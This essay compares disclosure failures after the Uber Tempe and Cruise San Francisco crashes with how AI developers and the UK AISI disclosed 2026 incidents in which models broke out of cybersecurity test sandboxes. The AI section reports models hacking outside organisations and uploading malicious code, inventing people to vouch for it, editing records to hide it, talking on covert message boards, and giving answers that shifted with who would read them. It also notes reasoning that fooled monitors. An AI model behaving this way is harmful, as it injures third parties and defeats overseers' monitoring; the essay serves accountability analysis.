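# Incident disclosure failures at self-driving car companies and their lessons for AI developers

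## The Tempe and San Francisco crashes and the agencies involved

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does all of the driving, at least under set conditions. Companies have tested these systems on American public roads since the 2010s, and some of their cars have hurt people who had no part in the test. After such a crash, the company has to explain what happened to regulators. It has a large advantage over them because it owns the recordings, sensor logs and software that show what the car did. A disclosure failure happens when a material fact about the crash does not reach the people entitled to it.

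Two self-driving car crashes have left an unusually full public record. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. The record is also relevant to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their systems also cause incidents (events in which a system does harm, or does something unintended that could have done harm), and they too hold most of the evidence.

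### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, shortly before ten at night. A Volvo XC90 was approaching at about 45 mph. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an automated driving system (ADS) still in development, which had been driving for about 19 minutes, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, used data from the car in its investigation. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events almost to the tenth of a second.

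| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Static, or along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
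| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not correctly predict her path. It based its predictions on an object's recent movement and a goal assigned by type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, had the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a newly detected object while she walked steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even that label would have helped only partly, because Uber's design did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

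At 1.5 seconds the ADS planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it found that she was fully in its path and the plan no longer worked. Uber's engineers had worried that the car would brake or swerve violently for hazards that did not exist, so they had limited its automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), building up no faster than 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding those limits, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards it would brake to the limit only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

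The limits on braking appear to have mattered as well as the one-second pause, which has drawn most of the attention. Braking that builds at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and the car had 1.2 seconds left.

The Volvo had factory-installed automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an obvious interest in the result.

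That left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. According to the NTSB, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start responding. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log showed no interaction at that time.

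The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also cited several failings at Uber as contributing factors, and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk and did too little to address automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Its oversight of operators was also ineffective. It relied on the operator to step in when the system failed, but seldom checked whether she was watching the road. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

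### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The Cruise car had nobody in it. The timings of this crash come from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Exponent's analysis became public, with redactions, when Cruise (2024) filed it with a California regulator, attached to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with government. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied and did not vouch for their completeness. The evidence is therefore less independent than the NTSB's for Tempe, although some of Exponent's findings are unfavorable to Cruise.

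At about 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at Market Street. The light turned green and both set off. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, facing oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking. She was on its hood and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds before it threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver later fled.

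She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, when it was 21.5 feet away. Its ADS had been tracking her as a pedestrian, but the tracking became intermittent after the Nissan hit her. The ADS sent its first braking and steering commands 0.25 seconds before contact, in response to something in the road that it had not identified. The car had slowed from 19.1 mph to about 18.6 mph when it hit her. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact.

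The stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. To choose its response to a collision, the ADS used object tracks from just before impact to estimate which part of the car had been hit. The estimate relied on lidar, the car's laser sensors, but the woman was by then so close that the car's body hid most of her from them. Only a raised leg was visible, off to one side, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision called for the milder response of pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its digital map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a valid place to stop.

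The car started moving again with the woman underneath it, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. Her feet and lower legs were visible in one of the side cameras the whole time. The ADS briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A discrepancy in the wheel speeds put the system into a degraded state, which made the car stop 8.8 seconds after first contact. Without that fault response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

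These two events should be judged separately. Exponent concluded that the first impact "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer who reviewed the same data, disputes this in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He points out that the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, and that 4.8 seconds before impact its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with the two colliding. The system checked only whether either of them would get in the car's way.

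Exponent's figures partly support Koopman's objection. To avoid hitting her, the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed, so it had no time to react to the landing itself. But the Nissan had hit her about two seconds earlier, in view of the car's cameras, and software designed to treat a collision in the next lane as a warning could have used that time. According to Exponent, people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. The car's first impact with her was therefore probably unavoidable for a human driver and for the car as Cruise had built it, but perhaps avoidable for a better-designed car.

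Responsibility for the second movement is much clearer. Neither the Nissan's driver nor the pedestrian caused it. Exponent identified the root cause as the system's mistake about where the impact had been, with the map error contributing. Exponent added that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's staff did not mention the second movement when they first briefed regulators.

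### Who regulates what

In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. This division doesn't fit well when a vehicle drives itself, and because of it Cruise had several agencies to inform, while Uber, in Arizona, had hardly any.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, investigates defects and can compel recalls. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has also required named companies to report certain crashes. When the NTSB published its report in 2019, NHTSA had no safety standards specific to automated driving and relied on voluntary self-assessments. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Aleksandar Bauranov argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026) that recall power is better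 suited to identical mass-produced parts, such as a faulty ignition switch, than to unsafe behaviour that recurs across companies. The aviation regulator can define an unsafe condition and require every operator to address it, and Bauranov wants Congress to give NHTSA a similar power over automated vehicles.

The NTSB investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It has no enforcement powers, so other bodies may decline to follow its recommendations. It does not assign blame, and by law nobody may use its accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. After the Tempe crash, the board recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona require developers to apply before testing.

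California splits its permits between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test cars with a human operator, test them without one, or deploy them for public use, and it can suspend those permits. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. Its powers have since grown. In April 2026 the DMV announced a general revision of the rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Since July 2026, police officers can issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

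The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service, and a company needs its authorisation to offer rides to the public and to charge for them. In the pilot programmes that CPUC (2022) described, companies could carry passengers on a test basis but could not collect fares. The deployment programmes allow fares, and the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* page says that companies must hold a DMV deployment permit to take part. A robotaxi company in San Francisco therefore answers to the DMV for its vehicles and to the CPUC for its passenger service, and information that reaches one agency may not reach the other.

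Arizona had almost nothing comparable. A 2015 executive order let companies test automated cars without applying for permission. A second order, issued less than three weeks before Herzberg's death, required companies to send the state's Department of Transportation a written statement, but only if they tested with nobody in the car. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it filed nothing. The department's main action in the case was to suspend Uber's testing eight days after the crash, on the governor's instructions.

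### Four forms of disclosure failure

A disclosure failure occurs when a fact does not reach the people who should receive it, regardless of intent. This matters in the San Francisco case because Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's people had set out to mislead regulators. A fact can be lost at four points without anyone lying.

A company may never collect the information that investigators later need. Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of data after the Tempe crash, but it had missed chances to gather other safety information. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. No one at Uber asked her to take a drug test that night, although company policy called for one and her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB found no evidence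 of impairment, but without a test result it had to rely on a police officer's examination.

Someone in the company may know what happened and not pass it on. On the night of the San Francisco crash, a contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled after the impact. According to the report Cruise published, what he understood at the scene did not reach the company's leadership in time to shape its response.

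Cruise's leadership knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's representatives did not mention it aloud in their first meetings with NHTSA and the DMV. They relied on a video to show it, and poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full.

A company may also give a wrong or incomplete account and fail to correct it later. Cruise's press team drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, which the team believed at the time. Within hours the company had the full video, but it kept giving the press an account that omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

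## How AI developers disclosed their models' break-ins in 2026

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and a British government institute acknowledged that AI models had attacked the computer systems of outsiders with no part in any test. The attacks happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers give a model hacking tasks to find out how much damage it could do. The testers switch off some of the model's safeguards to measure its full ability, and usually rely on a sandbox (an isolated set of computers) to keep it away from real targets. Uber took a similar risk in Tempe when it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and relied on the operator.

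### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, issued the first public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. It reported that its own monitoring had detected an intrusion earlier that week, that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish, and that the company had informed law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible.

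Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. During a hacking test, they had escaped their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the attack to OpenAI's agents partly by luck. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. OpenAI disclosed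 the connection to Hugging Face that day and to the public the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* was less positive and predicted questions about liability and disclosure standards.

In the July announcement OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert came six days after the intrusion had ended, and there had been earlier warnings that the announcement left out:

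- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or see what it meant.

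Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and by 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face.

This looks more like a failure of escalation than a decision to hide something. OpenAI had labelled its July findings preliminary, and it published the warnings itself five weeks later. Axios put them in the headline of *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's two accounts, published the same day, differed in how much regret they expressed. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) it wrote "should have".

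On 28 July OpenAI updated its announcement to say that agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. In September three independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software repository, in May, and that the attack was undisclosed. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running log of these cases, also records that OpenAI agents were found exchanging messages on public wikis, and that the Wikimedia Foundation later confirmed it had found some of their activity on its sites. OpenAI's own review was therefore not the only source of the facts, or always the first. Its July statement may still be correct, since the RubyGems attack may have been less serious than the Hugging Face intrusion.

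### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incidents dating from April. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

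Anthropic's disclosure was quick and fairly detailed, but it was also generous to the company. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), because Claude had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. It also listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, all in its own favour. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quoted an analyst's mocking paraphrase, "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3," and raised the possibility that the disclosure was partly marketing.

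Anthropic has since taken back the favourable reading. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems as well as the operational one. In a full assessment on 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said.

The assessment describes the two problems as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Its main evidence comes from the run that worried Anthropic most, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model's written reasoning mostly described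 the internet as simulated.

Anthropic tested that explanation. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real about 1 percent of the time. The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still took the harmful path a little under half the time, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet made it drop the original route every time. So the model's stated belief does not seem to have driven its behaviour.

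In another incident, an internal research model stopped attacking once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cited this in July as grounds for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later replayed the run, the model kept attacking in most of the continuations, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic also found that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four cases, never coordinated with other agents and pursued no goal beyond the assigned task. This is the company's assessment of its own product, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has an agreement to investigate the same incidents. Anthropic's own data also show that the model's answers about its actions depended somewhat on who it was told would read them. When researchers interrupted the Mythos 5 run to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time,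 and 27 percent when they told it that nobody overseeing the run would read the answer.

The July post was also incomplete. The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search missed it, and staff came across it in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic had reported in July that, in one of the original three incidents, a model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The September summary adds that the model also deleted records.

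### The UK institute, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Unlike the companies, it had given its agents internet access on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

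On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and within an hour staff had ended every run. They briefed the National Cyber Security Centre that day, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. AISI told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, before it published its findings on 4 August. It also accepted some of the blame, because it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to revisit that judgement.

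Anthropic's assessment, which found no concealment, did not cover this case. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI is not certain how far the agent understood that the people it was dealing with were real.

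Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days before the trouble at AISI began with one of the same models. Neither Anthropic's July post nor AISI's summary mentions either organisation warning the other.

The public learned of Meta's case from The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta confirmed it on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta's statement did not name the company that the model had entered, and Huo (2026) called it very brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would issue a full retrospective. In a letter about the case, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable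 when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal disclosure obligations.

Google waited longest to disclose its models' break-ins. Its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, again in a test run by Irregular, and Google learned of this at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It decided that the events did not require public disclosure and confirmed them only on 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them. According to the Journal, as quoted by Willison, Google's reasons were that the models had done the companies no harm and had stopped each time they determined that a target was real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security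 tests* (2026) accused Google in its headline of keeping quiet for months, which is a little unfair because Google had known for only about seven weeks, although the break-ins were four months old.

Google's reasoning is still weak. While the incidents stayed secret, nobody outside the company could check whether they had been harmless. Anthropic's replays also suggest that a model that stops once may not stop the next time, so a harmless outcome is weak evidence that the risk was low.

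| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When it happened** | 11–13 July | January (one incident); April or later (three) | 25–28 July | Unknown | May |
| **Who discovered it** | Hugging Face's monitoring; OpenAI traced its own role after an alert on 19 July | Anthropic's log searches: 24 July (three), August (one) | AISI's security monitoring, 28 July | Unknown | Unknown; Google learned of it at the end of July |
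| **Victims told** | Hugging Face knew of the intrusion; OpenAI told it the source on 20 July | From 27 July; all by 9 September | GitHub before 4 August; others, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Authorities told** | By Hugging Face, by 16 July; by OpenAI, unknown | Unknown | 28 July | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Public told** | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July (three); 9 September (fourth) | 4 August | 5 August, after a press report | 18 September, with a press report |
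| **Missing from first account** | Warnings since May; accounts on other services | Fourth incident; deleted records; signs of misalignment | No omission known | Name of the company entered | No account before the press report |
| **Corrected** | 28 July and 26 August; outsiders added more | 31 August and 9 September | No correction known | Retrospective promised; outcome unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published their first accounts within about a week of discovering what had happened, though Anthropic took longer to disclose the incident it found in August. Detecting the incidents took much longer, about seven months for Anthropic's January incident. For these three organizations, failing to collect the information did more damage than reluctance to disclose it.

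The dates are also the best evidence that disclosure helps other developers. OpenAI's announcement led directly to Anthropic's search, which led to the notice to Irregular on 27 July. Irregular began its own investigation. By 5 August, Meta had confirmed its incident and Google knew about its three. OpenAI had also reported by then, in a post that Willison quotes, that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular test. The timing suggests that each discovery prompted the next, though only Anthropic has said so. Irregular has promised a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

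### How far the comparison with cars holds

A serious car crash is hard to keep secret. Police came to the scene in Tempe, and a contractor photographed the blood on the street in San Francisco. Uber and Cruise could control what details people learned, but they could not hide that a crash had happened. After an AI incident, the developer may have the only evidence that anything happened. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered had not noticed the intrusion. Even Hugging Face, which detected an intrusion and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, could not tell where it had come from.

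This weakens any lesson that assumes a visible event. A carmaker can write a procedure for the hours after a crash, but an AI developer has to look for incidents first and may miss one, as Anthropic did. It also makes the case for candour much stronger, because an omission that no police officer or bystander can contradict may never be corrected.

Uber's car recorded speeds, positions and classifications, but a model's transcript also contains its running explanation of what it is doing, which can mislead the people who read it. The explanation can also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when researchers removed the reasoning. A developer can therefore have the complete record, report it in good faith and still get the central point wrong. A sensible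 developer would publish what the model did early, but wait to say why until someone has tested the model's explanation.

AI developers have a better reason for secrecy than self-driving car companies do. Attackers may learn a method from a detailed account of a break-in before the flaw is fixed, whereas a detailed account of a crash doesn't help anyone cause another. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had used, and published the technical details weeks later. Anthropic released one transcript and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. Full and immediate publication is therefore the wrong rule for AI developers, though it would have served Cruise well. But the risk of helping attackers justifies withholding only the method, since an attacker gains nothing from knowing that an incident occurred, when it happened or how many victims it had. Developers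 can still give the method in confidence to the victim and the authorities.

Harm from the AI break-ins is also more scattered than harm from the car crashes, each of which had one identifiable victim. The Mythos 5 upload reached 15 systems in about an hour, and OpenAI's agents used the credentials of people who had no dealings with OpenAI. When the damage to each person is small, nobody may have enough reason to complain, and the developer may struggle to work out whom to tell. These incidents were also far less serious than a death or a dragging, so the urgency and penalties appropriate to a fatal crash should not be applied to them without some adjustment. But people who don't know that an agent has used their password have no reason to change it, so they depend on the developer to find them.

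The largest gap between the two industries is in public authority. NHTSA can compel crash reports and recalls, and California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the crash. No agency has comparable long-standing powers over AI models. AISI tests them as a trusted partner of the developers. Existing law may or may not have required reports of the 2026 incidents, but new legislation would not necessarily have covered them. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on 23 July that named the Hugging Face break-in as an example, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only of events outside structured testing, which would exempt the break-in.

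For now, the lessons about penalties from Cruise's experience do not apply well to AI developers, because Cruise had a permit to lose and an AI developer in the same position may not. The public record depends largely on what developers choose to publish and what journalists, victims and independent researchers find.

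## Collecting warnings before anyone is hurt

Test operators, junior engineers and contractors are often the first to learn that a system is unsafe, and a company cannot disclose the problem until it learns of it too. Before the Tempe crash, people in Uber's self-driving unit knew about at least two of the weaknesses that contributed to it. They knew that operators used their phones while driving and that pedestrians crossed the road away from crosswalks. But the unit had no reliable way to turn that knowledge into decisions.

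### Uber's safety organisation in March 2018

The unit employed more than 1,000 people, 254 of them vehicle operators in Tempe. The NTSB found that the unit had no safety division and no manager working solely on the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations managed those risks while also running the tests, so the same person was expected both to keep the cars on the road and to decide when to take them off it. The unit also had no formal safety plan and few people with a background in safety management.

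In September and October 2017, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, watched the car's planned path and noted unusual events. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person, and that using one operator per car let it run more cars. The Volvo's own emergency braking was also switched off, so one distracted operator was enough to remove most of the protection. A safety manager's job would have included assessing the combined effect of those two decisions.

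Uber's test cars had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for this hazard, but the software's designers had not accounted for it.

Uber also knew that operators were using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phone use. Its policy called for dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Supervisors usually checked the in-car video only after someone had reported a possible violation, and they recorded a check only when it found one. Because Uber didn't know how many checks it had made, it could not tell whether 18 was a high number.

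Its crash records look reassuring at first. From September 2016 until just before Herzberg's death, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves:

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the test car from behind | 25 |
| Another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 |
| The test car hit something | 2 |
| A passer-by vandalised the stopped test car | 2 |

The test car hit something in two of the cases. In one, it struck a bent post in a bicycle lane. In the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Someone reading only this list would conclude that other drivers were the main danger.

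### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the fatal crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed an 890-word warning. According to The Information, which published the email that December, it went to Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber's self-driving unit, to Jon Thomason, the unit's vice-president of software, and to five other executives and lawyers.

Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, quotes his claim that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Miller added that several operators did not seem properly vetted or trained, and that operators were rarely fired for repeated infractions. He also recommended returning to two operators per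 car, according to The Verge Today (2018).

Miller's rate of damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in a month, while the NTSB's list averages about two a month. The NTSB counted only cars in autonomous mode, so Miller may have included cars that people were driving, or scrapes too small for Uber's list. The gap shows how much a safety record depends on what the company decides to count.

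Neither figure includes near misses, which were a large part of Miller's complaint. Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* describes a car that veered onto the pavement and kept driving along it until the operator belatedly stepped in. Miller also recalled being told that such incidents "happen all of the time" when he raised a near-crash from November 2017, according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018). The Verge Today reports that one near collision was not properly investigated until two weeks later.

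Accounts differ slightly on how Uber responded to Miller's email. The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash*, citing the Daily Mail, reports that none of the executives replied and that Miller left the company three days later. The Verge Today mentions one reply, in which Miller's own manager assured him that the company would look into the issues. Uber later said that its internal safety review had covered the email's contents, but the review took place after the crash.

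Five days is a short time to reorganise a test programme, but Uber could have put a second person back in each car, or paused testing, within days of the email. It did pause testing the day after the crash, and it had two people in each car when it resumed. A passenger-seat operator would probably have noticed that the driver was watching television. Still, the email is famous only because somebody died, so it would be easy to make too much of it.

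Miller's warning reached the right people, but no one at Uber had a duty to answer him. When seven people receive a warning and none of them has to decide anything, each can reasonably assume that someone else will decide what to do.

### A red light in San Francisco and no questions in Arizona

Uber had already shown how easily an incident can stay out of official records. On 14 December 2016 it began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the state's testing permit. That day a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of Uber's cars running a red light. Uber blamed human error and suspended the operator. In February 2017 The New York Times, citing two employees and internal documents, reported that the car had been driving itself and that Uber's mapping software had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the area. The employees spoke anonymously because they had signed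 non-disclosure agreements. The Times' account is more credible because it relies partly on Uber's own documents.

Uber argued that it did not need a permit because its cars required constant human supervision and so were not autonomous under California's rules. With a permit, Uber would have had to report crashes and file yearly figures on disengagements, when a human takes over from the software. California's DMV disagreed with Uber's argument and revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week after the launch. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, but obtained a California permit in March 2017.

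Even if the company had held the permit, the DMV might not have learned about the red light. The car hit nothing, and if the operator never took over, there was no disengagement to report. Rules that require reports of crashes and takeovers can miss a dangerous error if nobody corrects it and it happens to hurt no one.

Arizona asked for even less. Its governor set up an oversight committee for self-driving vehicles in 2015, but the committee met twice and collected no safety data. The transportation department also had no process for checking the written statements it received from companies testing empty cars. After its investigation, the NTSB (2019) wrote to Arizona asking it to require applications that include a plan for handling crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate them before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators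 to encourage other states to do the same.

### How a safety management system handles a warning

Airlines and companies in other hazardous industries use safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding risks and checking that the controls on them work. The NTSB's model, taken from aviation, has four components. Safety policy sets out responsibilities and methods. Risk management means deciding which controls are necessary, and safety assurance means testing whether they work and looking for new dangers. Safety promotion covers training and communication. The NTSB found Uber deficient in all four.

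Applied to Uber's car on the pavement, such a system would work roughly like this:

1. **Report.** The operator describes what happened on a standard form, even though nobody was hurt. Anyone else who saw it can do the same.
2. **Triage.** A safety specialist reads the report promptly, decides whether testing has to stop at once, and looks for similar cases.
3. **Risk assessment.** The specialist and the engineers estimate how likely a repeat is and how bad it could be. The actual damage is a poor guide, because the same error on a crowded pavement could kill someone.
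4. **Fix.** A named person changes the software, the training or the route by a set date, and someone else checks later that the change worked.
5. **Feedback.** The specialist tells the operator what the company decided and why.

The last step matters because people who never hear back tend to stop reporting, and because a reporter who sees the answer can point out that the company has misunderstood the problem. Miller evidently did not get an answer about the near misses that satisfied him, and he wrote to the unit's leaders instead.

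Uber made many safety changes before it returned to public roads on 20 December 2018. It created a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in safety management, and put an aviation specialist in charge of operational safety. It also moved the safety and training teams out of the operations department. Under a new "concern reporting" procedure, any employee could raise a problem and ask for testing to stop. Each car carried two operators again, and if the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on and limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

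These were real improvements, and they suggest that little had prevented Uber from making them earlier. The full safety management system was slower to build. Uber told the NTSB in May 2019 that it would take four to five years, but agreed to sell the unit in December 2020, so the system never had a full trial under Uber.

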